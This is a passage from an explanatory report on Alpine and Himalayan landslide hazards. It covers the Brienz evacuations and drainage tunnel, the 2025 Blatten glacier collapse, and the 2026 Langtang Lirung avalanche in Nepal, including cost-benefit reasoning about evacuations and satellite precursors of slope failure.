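The weekend visits ran from Friday to Sunday between 8:00 and 18:00. The Good Friday visit was cancelled partly because fog had disrupted the laser measurements, so the team could not reliably judge the short-term danger, according to March-Anzeiger's *Evakuierte dürfen Brienz am Karfreitag nicht betreten* (2025). The municipality texted residents each evening to tell them whether they could come the next day.

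On 1 May 2025 a panel of geologists told residents that further evacuations over the next five to ten years were "likely" because of the upper debris, "possible" because of the plateau and "unlikely" because of the other parts. Kanton Graubünden says residents understand such statements more easily than calculated risks. But "likely" could mean one more evacuation or ten, and nobody can weigh the word against what residents would lose by staying away.

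The panel's outlook lasted less than a year. After residents returned in January 2026, the geologist Reto Thöny told them that experts expected no more long evacuations in the coming years. According to Swissinfo's *Long-term return to landslide-threatened Swiss village deemed possible*, his reasons were the November collapse of the plateau and the success of a drainage tunnel.

### The drainage tunnel

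The tunnel runs through stable rock under the landslide. Workers drill upwards from it into the rock and the moving mass, and water drains out through the holes. This is meant to lower the water pressure and slow the slide. The canton budgeted about 40 million francs for the tunnel and set a target of less than 10 centimetres of movement a year in the village.

| Date | Speed of the village |
|---|---|
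| Autumn 2024 | about 250 cm a year |
| June 2025 | under 100 cm a year |
| December 2025 | 10 to 25 cm a year |
| November 2026 | under 5 cm a year |

By mid-June 2025 workers had drilled only about 18% of the planned length of drainage holes. The canton credits the slowdown mainly to these holes, but the weather had also been rather dry, and nobody could separate the two effects. Events in 2024 also suggest that drainage slows the slide. The moving ground had cut through earlier holes drilled from a shorter exploratory tunnel, and the village kept accelerating until autumn. But that year was unusually wet, so this evidence isn't conclusive either. The continued slowing since then makes dry weather a less likely explanation.

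Workers finished excavating the 2.3-kilometre tunnel in October 2026, and drilling should end by summer 2027. The holes already drain about 650 litres a minute, according to Baublatt's *Brienz GR bleibt noch lange in der roten Gefahrenzone* (2026), and the unstable rock above the village has also slowed.

That last result matters most for safety, and the experts had been unsure of it. In 2025 the panel thought the tunnel would probably slow some of the upper blocks but ruled out any effect on the upper debris. The Insel had not reacted noticeably to rain either, and its sliding surface probably lay above the water table. Single pieces can therefore still break away even if drainage stabilises most of the mountain, as the canton warns in its request.

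### Deciding when to go home

Officials can order an evacuation when there are signs that a slope may fail soon, but to end it they need evidence that the slope won't, or that the falling rock would stop short of the houses. In 2023 people went home 18 days after most of the Insel had fallen. In November 2025 the eastern plateau broke into rubble and the authorities ruled out a large collapse there, but they waited another 60 days, until the movement had been clearly slowing for weeks, before letting people return. Swissinfo's *Swiss landslide village habitable on Monday* cites a "significant reduction" in movement as the reason for the return.

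A partial collapse can make a slope look safer than it is. It removes support from the rock beside and above it and leaves loose debris on the slope. Only about 80% of the Insel fell in June 2023, and a week later the rest was moving at up to 10 centimetres a day, the speed that had preceded the first evacuation. The municipality called the village safe 12 days after that measurement. It was right about the Insel, since the next alarm came from elsewhere, but its statement covered only the dangers that geologists had identified by then.

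A slowdown, especially a short one, is also weak evidence of safety. In 2023 the Insel's acceleration eased several times before the block collapsed, and at Preonzo the factories reopened after two days and had to close again four days later. At Brienz the debris reacted to rain, so a quiet spell in January was a poor guide to the next wet spring. Südostschweiz's *Brienz setzt ohne Vazerol auf einen Neuanfang* (2026) reports that the mountain had calmed further by September 2026, so the municipality's decision looks better now than it could have then.

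Meanwhile, the cost of waiting adds up. The next table shows how likely a deadly slide during the absence must be for staying away to be just worth its cost. The calculation uses the same figures as the example of the invented Swiss village, 150 francs per person per day and 7 million francs per life.

| Time away | Cost per person | Break-even if half would die | Break-even if one in ten would die |
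|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,050 francs | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 52 days | 7,800 francs | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 62 weeks | 65,100 francs | 1.9% | 9.3% |

Each week, officials should compare the cost of the next week of evacuation with the danger in that week, because the money for past weeks is gone whatever they decide. If neither has changed, the right decision after 60 weeks is the same as after one, so the last row is not a reason to go home after a year.

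In practice, each week away costs more than the last, as people start to settle elsewhere. One resident told DW in November 2024 that his house was part of his retirement plan and that security "doesn't just mean survival". If such losses made a week away cost ten times as much, the break-even probability would still be only 0.3%, assuming a collapse would kill half the people. Experts can't estimate such small probabilities accurately, which is probably why the municipality waited for events anyone could check, such as the break-up of the plateau.

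Suppose that going home and leaving again costs each person 2,000 francs in transport, lost work and rehousing animals. Each week at home saves 1,050 francs, so a return has to last about two weeks to recover that cost, even if the slope is perfectly safe. Officials therefore have good reason to wait a little longer than a week-by-week comparison would suggest.

Daytime visits avoid much of this problem. A resident who came for all three days of a weekend spent 30 of the week's 168 hours in the village, less than a fifth of the exposure of someone living there. Visitors are also awake and can leave quickly. The municipality could cancel visits at a few hours' notice, and did so. For people worried about burst pipes, gardens or valuables, the benefit of a few hours at home may far outweigh the risk.

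### Moving away for good

Given the canton's risk figures, some residents may never want to come back. Even with monitoring and early warning, a permanent resident of Brienz had a yearly risk of about 1 to 2 in 10,000 of dying in a rockfall or slide. The usual Swiss target is 1 in 100,000. The canton treats the higher risk as tolerable because it assumes that residents know about it and accept it. It expects the risk to fall to about 5.8 in 100,000 once the tunnel has taken effect, which is still nearly six times the target. The calculation covers only known dangers.

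Since the risk would stay above the target, the canton offered to help pay for voluntary moves. In August 2025 it estimated the cost at 55.6 million francs for moving about a third of the village and 166 million for moving all of it. Under its plan, the canton and the federal government would cover 90%, and the municipality intended to pass the remaining 10% on to those who moved. Swissinfo reported that 40 parties, more than the authorities had expected, had registered by the deadline at the end of September, after ten months of evacuation.

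Residents who register have to agree to the demolition of their old houses, because the subsidy pays for removing people from danger permanently. On the day of the return, blue News' *Brienz residents return to their village* reported criticism of this rule. It also described a villager, Hermann Bossi, who was carrying his belongings back in and said he wasn't afraid of the rock. Residents who prefer to wait have little financial protection. The cantonal building insurer can pay out in full if the landslide wrecks a house or if the authorities permanently ban its use, but an evacuation alone, even one of 62 weeks, doesn't qualify for full payment.

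After the return, the municipality let people withdraw their registrations or submit new ones. Demand did not fall after the slope calmed, and by August 2026 owners of main and second homes had submitted 42 requests. In July the municipal assembly had approved a gross credit of 82.56 million francs, according to Südostschweiz's *Millionenkredit genehmigt* (2026). That is almost 2 million francs per request.

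Safety alone is a poor justification for that sum. If preventing one death is valued at 7 million francs, removing a yearly risk of death of 2 in 10,000 is worth 1,400 francs a year per person, or 70,000 francs over 50 years. Moving also frees people from further evacuations and from living in houses that the ground is pulling apart, which may matter more to them. But the canton of Graubünden says that only the risk from falling rock can legally justify a preventive move.

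The municipality had planned a new settlement for Brienz residents at Vazerol, although the canton's experts saw a possible danger there from another part of the same slope. Baublatt's *Bergsturz* (2026) reported that the municipality dropped the site in August 2026 because not everyone with rights to the building land agreed. Later that month the assembly chose Tiefencastel and Alvaneu instead, according to La Télé's *Brienz (GR) : Tiefencastel et Alvaneu choisis pour le relogement* (2026). An earlier survey of residents had found little interest in either. Meanwhile, the population of Brienz is growing again.

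In November 2026 the canton's hazard commission said that Brienz would probably stay in the red hazard zone, where it has been since 2017, for at least another ten years. The upper part of the village is still exposed to falling rock, and the commission doesn't expect to be able to assess the long-term risk fully before then. Until it does, owners can renovate their houses, but nobody can build a new one.

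## Blatten, Switzerland, 2025: an evacuation in time, and a collapse larger than expected

On 19 May 2025 officials ordered the evacuation of Blatten, a village of 300 in the Lötschental valley in canton Valais, because they expected the mountain above a nearby glacier to collapse in one piece. Residents had 90 minutes to leave, a historian told Tagblatt (2025). The residents of Brienz had three days in 2023. The mountain above Blatten never collapsed in one piece, but on 28 May the glacier broke off and buried most of the village under rock and ice, killing one man.

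### An observer, a glacier and a peak

The Birch glacier lay below the Kleines Nesthorn, a peak of about 3,340 metres. Snow and ice avalanches from the glacier hit local infrastructure in December 1993 and December 1999, and the authorities have watched it since (Farinotti, Huss and colleagues, 2025, *Fact sheet for the now-collapsed Birchgletscher, Switzerland*). Other Swiss glaciers were shrinking, but from about 2019 the front of this one advanced by some 50 metres. Its lower end also thickened by up to 15 metres between 2017 and 2023. Farinotti and colleagues think debris from rockfalls covered the ice and slowed its melting.

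The authorities were watching for ice avalanches, but their monitoring also picked up the movement of the rock, according to Carrel, Gassner and colleagues (2026) in *Monitoring of the "Kleines Nesthorn" and of the Birch Glacier*. In *The Blatten landslide in Switzerland*, an interview published by the European Geosciences Union, the geomorphologist Christophe Lambiel credits the local natural hazard observer with the first alert. He says the peak had been moving a few centimetres a year and sped up to several metres a day around 13 May.

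### Fifteen days in May

The table draws on *The exceptional ice-rock avalanche of Blatten in Valais (CH)* by CNR-IRPI, an Italian research institute; *Monitoring Kleines Nesthorn, Lötschental* by Geoprevent, the firm that supplied the radar at Trift; Météo & Radar's *Versant instable* (2025); Swissinfo's *Landslide threat*; and press reports from those days.

| Date in 2025 | On the mountain | Response |
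|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 May | The rock speeds up; a debris flow runs down the gully | The observer raises the alert |
| 17 May | More rock threatens the south of the village | About 100 people leave in the evening |
| 19 May | The rock has moved 17 metres in three days; about 300,000 m³ falls | Everyone must leave except in two areas; a radar starts work |
| 22 May | The ice moves at 0.5 to 0.8 metres a day | The village stays closed |
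| 24 May | About two thirds of the loose rock has fallen; the ice moves at 4 to 4.5 metres a day | The village stays closed |
| 27 May | The ice moves at about 10 metres a day and pieces break off its front | Geoprevent installs a camera beside the glacier |
| 28 May, morning | Ice and debris reach the river Lonza for the first time | The village stays closed |
| 28 May, 15:24 | Almost the whole lower glacier breaks away | |

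The radar arrived on the day of the evacuation, so the officials must have relied on the observer, the older instruments and the visible rockfalls. In the last hours before the collapse, the camera recorded the ice moving at several tens of metres a day.

About 9.3 million cubic metres of rock and ice came down, according to Kang, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics and precursors of the 2025 Blatten rock–ice avalanche*. Jacquemart, Brondex and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing the 2025 Nesthorn-Birchgletscher hazard cascade*, put the ratio of rock to ice at about 3 to 1. The avalanche reached 200 kilometres an hour, crossed the valley floor and climbed 240 metres up the other side. It buried 130 houses, and State Councillor Ganzer said it had destroyed 90% of the village, according to DW's *Switzerland* (2025). Insurers estimated the damage at 320 million francs.

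Seismometers in local schools recorded the main avalanche for about one minute, a Lausanne team reported in *The avalanche disaster in Blatten* (IMC 2025), a collection of workshop abstracts. A detection alarm like the one at the Illgraben would therefore have been useless to the village.

### What the experts expected

On 19 May geologists feared that the whole peak would fall within hours. Instead it fell in pieces over several days, which AFP's report in TerraDaily called the best-case scenario. Small rockfalls don't travel far, and for more than a week no rock reached the houses. Shortly before the collapse, Petley wrote on his landslide blog that the smaller falls had reduced the risk of a major rock slope failure. By then attention had shifted to the glacier.

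But the rock that fell on 19 May without reaching the village landed on the glacier, and its weight caused the glacier to collapse on 28 May.

Lambiel thought that the glacier, too, would go gradually, destroyed bit by bit by ice avalanches, and admits that he had not imagined it could break up all at once. On 27 May and the next morning, ice kept falling from the front in limited amounts, as he had expected. Guillaume Favre-Bulle, now the cantonal geologist, was watching the webcam when the rest came down. He said later that "the worst-case scenario had become reality", according to blue News' *Danger in Blatten VS not yet averted* (2026). The phrase suggests that the canton had at least thought of a large collapse, though it doesn't show how likely anyone considered it.

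Glaciers had detached after rockfalls before. In 2002 rock and ice fell onto the Kolka glacier in the Russian Caucasus, which sped up and then detached completely. About 130 million cubic metres of ice travelled up to 19 kilometres and killed at least 125 people. A rock avalanche hit the Sedongpu glacier in Tibet in 2017. The ice sped up from 1–3 metres a day to 25 metres a day over nine months, then detached in October 2018. Farinotti and colleagues list both cases as partly similar to Blatten. Both glaciers were far larger than the Birch glacier, and an Alpine geologist with days to decide would naturally have thought first of Alpine cases. The closest Alpine precedent was at Bondo in 2017, where eight people died when 3 million cubic metres of rock hit a small glacier, swept part of it away and turned into a debris flow.

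The inverse velocity method would not have helped much in predicting the date of the collapse. A straight line through the inverse ice speeds of 22 and 24 May reaches zero within half a day of the second reading, but the glacier held for four more days. A line through the inverse speeds of 24 and 27 May gives 29 May, one day late. Rock was still landing on the ice during the first interval, so much of that acceleration was a response to a growing load, as the accelerations at Veslemannen were a response to rain. The village was already empty, and officials needed to know how much would fall at once, which they could not determine from speeds.

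### Why it broke away almost whole

Farinotti and colleagues estimate that the rock on the glacier amounted to 3 million cubic metres, or about 9 million tonnes, and that the collapse affected 0.14 square kilometres of ice. Spread evenly, the rock weighed about 64 tonnes per square metre, equal to 70 metres of ice. The ice itself had a volume of 3 million cubic metres, so it averaged about 21 metres thick over that area, with a maximum of 40 metres. Within about ten days, the weight on the bed and the force pulling the ice downhill therefore both rose more than fourfold.

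Jacquemart and colleagues now estimate the load at around 4 million cubic metres. Neither figure accounts for all the rock in the avalanche, and the rest presumably includes older debris on the glacier and material the avalanche eroded along its path.

Farinotti and colleagues emphasise the role of water. Ice at its melting point melts a little under extra pressure, and they estimate that the weight of the rock produced a layer of about 10 millimetres of water almost at once. As the glacier moved faster, friction at its bed added about 5 millimetres a day, and melting snow and light rain added more. The rising water pressure let the ice slide faster.

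Julien Brondex and two colleagues modelled the collapse and reported in a workshop abstract that the load alone may have been enough to cause it.

1. Under the new weight, the stress along large parts of the bed exceeded what hard rock can normally resist, even with no water pressure at all.
2. The overloaded parts slipped and passed their share of the load to neighbouring parts. With a friction coefficient below about 0.4, the whole glacier in the model accelerated to 10 metres a day or more within a few days, close to the measured speed.
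3. Since friction could no longer hold the ice, it was held mainly by pressing against the uphill sides of bumps in the bed about 30 metres across. On the downhill sides, the ice lifted off the rock.
4. Once the ice had lifted off over a critical area, the remaining contact couldn't hold it, and the glacier came away.

This would explain why a slow crumbling turned into a single collapse. At a frozen hanging glacier, cracks separate the front from stable ice further up, but at Blatten the entire lower glacier came loose. ETH researchers measured ice temperatures after the collapse because nobody knew whether the glacier had been frozen to its bed or sliding over it. The two explanations are compatible, and the model does not rule out an important role for water.

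Researchers also haven't settled what set off the final break. The authorities said that a large section of the mountain's flank slid off and gave the last push, according to *What glacier researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier*, an article from the Swiss Federal Institute for Forest, Snow and Landscape Research (WSL). In the same article, Daniel Farinotti says it is unclear whether an outside push or changes inside the glacier were decisive. Seismic records give some support to the second explanation. *Seismic precursors to the Blatten, Switzerland landslide revealed by unsupervised machine learning* separates the vibrations of sliding ice from those of rockfalls and finds that the slip accelerated during the last two days. This suggests that the glacier was already failing when the flank came down.

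### How far it ran

A simple rule for runout compares the height that a mass falls, H, with the horizontal distance it covers, L. The ratio f = H/L is smaller for larger masses. In 1973 Adrian Scheidegger fitted a formula to past rock avalanches, with the volume V in cubic metres:

log₁₀ f = 0.624 − 0.157 · log₁₀ V

The table applies it to a drop of 1,200 metres, about the drop from the Birch glacier to the valley floor.

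| Volume | f | Angle of the line from top to end | Horizontal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 m³ (largest rockfall before the collapse) | 0.58 | 30° | 2.1 km |
| 3 million m³ | 0.41 | 22° | 2.9 km |
| 9 million m³ | 0.34 | 19° | 3.5 km |

An avalanche with thirty times the volume therefore runs about 1.4 kilometres further, so the area in danger depended heavily on whether the glacier would fall in pieces or all at once. The formula leaves out the effects of bends, gullies and the opposite slope, and the distances that individual avalanches travel vary widely around its estimates.

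Dominik May and two colleagues tested the rule on Blatten in one of the workshop abstracts. With the 19° angle for 9 million cubic metres, a simple geometric model covered almost the entire area that the avalanche hit, including the stretch up the opposite slope, but it spread the debris too far to the sides. A more physically based flow model with the same angle matched only about 60% of the area.

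Other teams needed much less friction to reproduce the avalanche. A simulation by Hervé Vicari and Johan Gaume required a friction angle of about 13°, and one by Jiahui Kang's group required about 7°, which is lower than the usual rules predict for a slide of this size. Kang's group reports that the avalanche went further than models had forecast. Ice and trapped water both lower friction. Kang and colleagues found that water passes only slowly through the fine material in the deposit, which would have kept the water pressure high. Bellwald (2026) adds in *Anatomy of the Blatten rock-collapse debris-ice avalanche (28 May 2025)* that rain on 28 May probably soaked the debris while it lay on the glacier.

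These angles are not directly comparable, since each model uses friction in its own way, but they show how hard it is to map in advance how far a collapse will reach. Baublatt reports that Gaume's simulation of an earlier rockslide correctly predicted that the slide would stop a few dozen metres short of the first houses. His team had estimated the friction cautiously from tests on the rock. No such test exists for a mixture of rock, ice and water whose proportions nobody knows until it falls.

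May's team proposes using many past avalanches to estimate a range of friction angles and the probability that the real angle will be lower than each one. Officials could then evacuate the area that the debris has at least, say, a 1% chance of reaching, using the kind of probability the cost-loss rule requires. The method would need a good collection of past rock-ice avalanches, and researchers have studied only a few.

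### The edge of the zone

Rock from the peak and ice from the glacier would come down the same gully towards the same houses, so an evacuation ordered for a rock collapse also protected people from a glacier collapse, provided that officials kept it in force after the first danger had faded. They did so even though the peak had shed most of its loose rock by 24 May. If they had tied the order to the peak alone, there would have been a case for sending people home that week.

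The change of scenario mattered more at the edges of the zone. On 17 May officials evacuated only the southern part of the village, near the gully. Two days later they evacuated everything except the hamlets of Weissenried and Eisten. Weissenried stands about 200 metres above the valley floor on the opposite slope. The debris ran up that slope and narrowly missed the hamlet, but the dust cloud and air blast reached its houses. Geoprevent had parked a van on that side of the valley because the evacuation prevented its crew from driving it out, and the blast broke some of its windows.

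Accounts have differed on whether the man who died, a 64-year-old who kept sheep, was outside the evacuation zone or had stayed inside it. According to Stol's *Nach Gletschersturz in der Schweiz Angst vor Flutwelle*, police searched for him on the morning after the collapse at Tennmatten, down the valley from the village. An excavator operator found his body there on 24 June. Le News' *Human remains found in the Blatten debris* (2025) reports that police said he had been at his stable. World Radio Switzerland's *Human remains found in Blatten* places him outside the zone, and press reports put the spot about 300 metres beyond its edge.

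The police statements therefore establish where he was, but the position of the boundary comes from press reports. Jacquemart and colleagues also describe the village as completely evacuated by then. The evidence suggests that he had not disobeyed any order and that the avalanche went beyond the area officials thought it could reach. The Valais public prosecutor opened an investigation into his death.

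The cost-loss rule can justify closing a pasture to protect a single shepherd. Nine days away cost 1,350 francs at the rate used for the invented Swiss village. If he spends a quarter of his time in the path of the avalanche and would certainly die if it came, closing the pasture is justified once the chance of debris reaching it exceeds about 1 in 1,300. Keeping a farmer from about a hundred sheep costs more than lodging him, but even at ten times the cost the threshold is only about 1 in 130. However, the rule works only for scenarios that someone has assigned a probability, and most experts were not expecting this one.

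The historical record gave little reason to expect the collapse. Blatten has existed since at least 1433, and Bellwald, a geologist with local roots, found that snow avalanches occurred in the valley every two years on average and floods every 16. The records mention no rock avalanche. The canton's hazard map covered events likely to occur at least once in 300 years and did not mark the village as at risk from a collapse like this one.

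### The next link: a dammed river

The debris blocked the Lonza river, which then flooded most of the houses that the avalanche had not destroyed. Scientists call such a sequence a cascade or a chain of hazards, because each event creates the conditions for the next. Islam et al. (2025) describe one in Canada in 2020, when a landslide of about 50 million tonnes fell into a mountain lake, raised a wave about 100 metres high and sent a flood down Elliot Creek.

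Officials at Blatten handled the risk of a flood downstream well. They had the Ferden reservoir further down the valley emptied before the collapse, and on the night of the collapse they moved people away from the river in the next two villages. The reservoir holds 1.7 million cubic metres and the new lake reached about 1 million, so the empty reservoir could have held all of the lake's water, though perhaps not the mud with it. The river cut through the debris within days, and residents of the lower villages could return by 6 June.

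The detachment of a loaded glacier was an unfamiliar hazard, and officials had only a few days of measurements to recognise it. Engineers have more experience with floods behind landslide dams and can estimate their volume from the shape of the valley.

### Could the warning have come earlier?

Satellites had recorded the mountain's movement for years before the collapse. ESA's *Satellite radars reveal early signs of slope instability* describes how a team later went through archived images from Japanese and Argentine satellites with a long radar wavelength. Part of the Kleines Nesthorn was already moving slowly in 2016 and 2017. Its speed was up to 50 centimetres a year by 2023 and more than 150 in August 2024. Lambiel gives a much lower known rate of a few centimetres a year, but the figures may refer to different parts of the mountain.

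If the figure of 50 centimetres a year applies to the summer of 2023, the inverse speed fell from 2 to 0.67 years per metre over the next year. A straight line through those two values reaches zero about half a year later, in February 2025, three months before the real acceleration. That error is on the safe side and small enough for the estimate to be useful, but the estimate relies on two rough values and on hindsight.

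Such a line would not justify evacuating a village, but it would have been a good reason to bring in a radar. The radar at Trift cost 400 francs a day. At that rate, running one from September 2024 to the evacuation would have cost about 100,000 francs. People might have had days to pack instead of 90 minutes, and geologists would have had months to consider how the glacier might respond to the load on it.

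The satellite work was retrospective, however, and nobody yet monitors slopes this way routinely. Andrea Manconi, one of the researchers, says the methods still need refining before they can support decisions in time. The new NISAR satellite should make the images easier to get. Someone will still have to choose which of the many moving slopes to examine closely, and Lambiel suggests starting with those above glaciers.

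Seismic records would have given less notice. A seismometer on the nearby Lauchernalp registered about 700 rockfalls in the two weeks before the collapse, according to WSL's *Erdbebensensoren enthüllen, was beim Fels- und Eissturz von Blatten geschah*, an article of September 2026. Kang and her colleagues estimated from the seismic signals that 3.75 million cubic metres of rock had fallen. A comparison of terrain maps from before and after gave 3.5 million. If a team could make such estimates as the rocks fall, it would know the load on a glacier from day to day, even in cloud or darkness. The Blatten analysis was done after the collapse, and WSL cautions that too few rock-ice collapses have been studied so far for reliable warnings.

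Officials would have learned little from the accelerating slip in the last two days, since the radar and the camera also showed the ice speeding up. The slip might have mattered at Tennmatten if someone had read it as a sign that the entire glacier was coming loose.

The observer therefore gave the first warning that anyone acted on. Local observers cost little, notice changes that nobody planned to measure and can phone an official directly, but they need sleep and can't see through cloud. Blatten had an observer, a monitored glacier and experts nearby. Unwatched mountains have none of these, as the 2026 collapse of Langtang Lirung in Nepal showed.

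### Publishing the measurements

Geoprevent reports that the local authorities published the radar data to explain the evacuation. The data can't be why people left so quickly, because the radar delivered its first results after the order. Residents could hear the rockfalls and had seen their neighbours leave two days earlier. The published speeds may have made the following nine days easier to accept, when the expected collapse of the peak did not happen. We can only guess at this effect, because there is no comparison group and there were no refusals to study.

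The radar had to send about a gigabyte a day over the mobile network, and the many journalists in the valley were using up its capacity. The provider gave the radar priority, and the team added a satellite link as a backup. The mobile network had been the weakest part of the warning system at Preonzo too.

Bellwald reports that most people are willing to return to a rebuilt Blatten, and he attributes this partly to the timely evacuation. Insurance payments, donations and special rules for the village also play a part.

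### The hazard that remains

Days after the collapse, Swissinfo reported that several hundred thousand cubic metres of loose rock remained on the peak and that the debris was too unstable for anyone to work on. In January 2026 Favre-Bulle said that a million cubic metres could still fall overnight. No large glacier tongue remains below for falling rock to load, so the same chain of events can't simply repeat, but a big rockfall could set off debris flows or enlarge the lake.

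The deposit is itself a hazard because it contains about 3 million cubic metres of ice, which will shift the ground as it melts. The canton wants to dig large trenches to drain it, which experts think could take about five years. Nobody will build there again, although farmers may eventually get some of the land back. By January the canton's natural hazards office had paid for or subsidised about 20 million francs' worth of work at Blatten.

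The canton updated its hazard map in November 2025, and about 70% of the destroyed village is now in the red zone. Bellwald expects residents to return to new building land by 2029. Geoprevent has added cameras and GPS receivers to its emergency installation and made it a long-term monitoring system to protect the people who clear debris and build.

In July 2026 a bus began running again to the Fafleralp, at the head of the valley. The new road passes below another glacier, the Öigschtchummu, which sheds ice. SRF's *Lötschental* reports that the canton monitors the glacier and that a traffic light on the road is meant to stop vehicles in an emergency, as at Planpincieux.

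The canton watches 150 sites. In December 2025 its parliament rejected nine additional posts for the natural hazards office, and Favre-Bulle said it would have to put some projects ahead of others.

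## Langtang Lirung, Nepal, 2026: a collapse without a forecast

On the morning of 26 August 2026, about 100 million cubic metres of rock and ice fell from the north face of Langtang Lirung, a mountain in Nepal close to the Chinese border. The debris turned into a flood of mud and boulders that killed thousands of people along the Trishuli river and its tributaries. The first mass warning in Nepal went out about 20 minutes after the collapse, whereas officials at Blatten had evacuated the village nine days before the collapse there.

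### The collapse and the flood

In an early analysis for Eos, Petley (2026) put the top of the break at about 5,140 metres above sea level and its foot 1,150 metres lower. Drone images of the scar show that the mass slid on a surface within the bedrock and carried down the hanging glacier above it. A radar study put the volume at 99 million cubic metres (EconoTimes, *NISAR Study Finds Slope Movement Before Nepal's August Avalanche*, 2026), while ICIMOD, an intergovernmental research centre in Kathmandu, estimated 132 million (Choubey, *New satellite analysis reveals early warning signs*, 2026).

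The debris ran down the valley of the Lhende Khola, a small river, to Gyirong Port, a Chinese border post. Li (2026), in *When a high-mountain slope failure cascades downstream*, measures the route at 21.8 kilometres, with a drop of 3.4 kilometres. Cameras at the port recorded the flood about seven minutes after the collapse, so it averaged about 52 metres a second. The debris also dammed the Lhende Khola for a time. Rauniyar (2026) writes in *The Langtang Collapse* that the breach of this dam may explain why the flood was larger than the collapse alone would have produced.

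For a volume of 100 million cubic metres, Scheidegger's runout formula gives a ratio of drop height to horizontal travel distance of f = 0.23, so a mass that drops 3.4 kilometres should travel about 15 kilometres. A hazard zone mapped with that formula would not have reached the port. The flood travelled nearly 100 kilometres, according to USGS (2026), because the rock-ice avalanche had picked up water and become a debris flow, which the formula doesn't describe.

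The time of the collapse is in some dispute. ICIMOD cites an analysis that dates it to 25 August, and ICIMOD suggests that the next morning's seismic signal came from a dam breach. A satellite image from 25 August still shows the slope in place, so the collapse would have happened later that day. If ICIMOD is right, the river was blocked for hours before the flood, and people downstream might have noticed the water level drop.

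On 3 December Nepal's disaster authority declared 3,915 missing people dead, 3,292 of them Nepalis and 623 foreigners, according to ABC News' *Nepal declares thousands missing in August floods dead, clearing way for closure* (2026). IANS's *Nepal declares 3,915 missing persons dead following devastating August floods* (2026) adds the 1,451 deaths already confirmed, for a total of 5,366 in Nepal. That total may count some people twice, because hundreds of recovered bodies are still unidentified, according to The Straits Times' *Nepal declares dead thousands missing since August floods* (2026), and some of them are probably among the 3,915. The toll may also rise, because the October list had 5,745 missing and the authority expects to declare more of them dead. China has reported 43 dead and 519 missing on its side.

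### What was under observation

According to Rauniyar, nobody had seen a reason to monitor the north face. Nepal's experts had concentrated on glacial lakes, and a 2020 inventory by ICIMOD and the UN Development Programme listed 47 potentially dangerous ones. The collapse came from a slope with no lake, so even a perfect inventory of lakes would not have included it. The 2020 inventory also omitted the source of a flood that hit the same river system in 2025. The August flood was the fourth large one there in 14 months.

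The rivers had gauges, but the flood destroyed four of them, at Bhote Koshi, Syabrubesi, Betrawati and Malekhu. At Galchhi the Trishuli rose nine metres in half an hour, Rauniyar reports.

Satellites had passed over the slope all summer, and anyone could download much of what they recorded. The October study of NISAR data doesn't mention whether anyone looked at the readings before the collapse.

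### Was the slope moving?

Several teams have since searched the satellite archives, and most found some movement. Their speeds differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Manoochehr Shirzaei, a geophysicist at Virginia Tech, used radar interferometry on Sentinel-1 images from 8 January to 18 August. He found rock and ice near the failure zone moving at about 10 millimetres a month and speeding up, according to Gizmodo's *Satellites Watched a Himalayan Glacier Speed Up for Weeks* (2026). ICIMOD used the same satellites and reported up to 40 centimetres of movement between 7 July and 24 August, a rate about 25 times as high. The NISAR study found movement in the area that later fell, in four intervals between 20 June and 19 August. NDTV's *Flood Warning Systems Failed In Nepal. Can Satellites Strengthen Them?* reports that a researcher at Chang'an University in China, also using NISAR, found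 "meter-scale" total movement, and that Spatial Sense, an Indian company, found movement of 51 millimetres a year between April and August, up from 18 in the 2025 melt season.

Part of this disagreement may come from the method. A Sentinel-1 reading repeats with every 2.8 centimetres of movement. At ICIMOD's speed, the ground would move 10 centimetres between passes 12 days apart, which analysts could easily mistake for much less. The slope also faces partly north, and radar satellites barely detect movement in that direction. The teams may also have measured different things, since glacier ice commonly moves 10 to 200 metres a year, at least 80 times as fast as Shirzaei's figure.

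Optical images have no such ambiguity, but they are less precise. Wang and colleagues tracked recognisable patches of ice from one Sentinel-2 image to the next and compared the hanging glacier with the main glacier beside it, which stayed in place. According to Petley (2026), in *Precursory deformation for the 26 August 2026 Nepal landslide*, they concluded that the bedrock failure may have had measurable precursors. The clearest evidence comes from Carlà and colleagues, who published images fine enough to show details of 30 to 50 centimetres. Petley (2026) writes in *High resolution imagery of the Langtang Lirung landslide* that these images clearly show deformation in the rock before the failure. He singles out one from 17 June, ten weeks before the collapse.

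Petley (2026), in *Precursory movement for the Langtang Lirung landslide in Nepal*, compared Planet Labs images taken on 12 and 25 August and saw surprisingly few signs of a coming failure. These images are coarser than Carlà's, but he points out that an optical warning system would probably have to rely on them. They can show warning signs on other slopes. Eos reported that a Planet image of the Wanlixi slope, taken the day before it failed in June 2026, shows clear distress and a cloud of dust.

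The firmest negative result comes from Geopera, a satellite-data company. Weedman (2026), in *Could the Bhote Koshi Collapse Have Been Predicted?*, tracked the ice on eight cloud-free days between May and 24 August. It moved less than 2 metres in a hundred days, about 2 centimetres a day, and did not accelerate. But the ice Weedman tracked lies at 5,800 metres, more than 600 metres above the top of the break in Petley's account and in the NISAR study, so it may never have fallen. Weedman also measured a higher speed than ICIMOD did, so the result is evidence against acceleration, not movement.

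Li found no unambiguous large change in six Sentinel-2 images, the last taken 46 hours before the collapse. He warns that such snapshots cannot show that the slope was not moving.

Radar and high-resolution images both indicate that the slope was probably moving by early summer. The evidence that it was speeding up is much weaker and comes mainly from Shirzaei's series, which ended eight days before the collapse.

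### Could anyone have forecast the date?

All of these analysts knew which slope had fallen and when, so none of their results is a prospective forecast. If one of the speeds had been available in mid-August, a forecaster could have converted it into an estimate of the days left before the collapse. The table does this for each speed, using the relations between speed and remaining time at Mount Beni and at Vajont.

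| Measurement | Speed per day | Days left, as at Mount Beni | Days left, as at Vajont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial Sense, 51 mm a year | 0.14 mm | about 700 | about 1,900 |
| Shirzaei, 10 mm a month | 0.33 mm | about 300 | about 800 |
| ICIMOD, up to 40 cm in 48 days | 8 mm | 12 | 32 |
| Weedman, 2 cm a day | 20 mm | 5 | 14 |

A forecast based on Shirzaei's speed would have given the slope ten months, when it had about a week left. ICIMOD's average gives a forecast close to the truth if the forecaster happens to choose Mount Beni. The ice had moved at Weedman's speed since May, so although that speed appears to give the best forecast, the same calculation would have predicted a collapse within five days on every day of the summer.

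A better method is to fit the slope's own inverse speed. That takes at least three speed measurements and therefore four satellite passes, which span 36 days for NISAR. But many slopes accelerate mostly in the last few days before they fail. The Trift glacier doubled its speed in two days just before it fell, and a change like that can happen between two passes.

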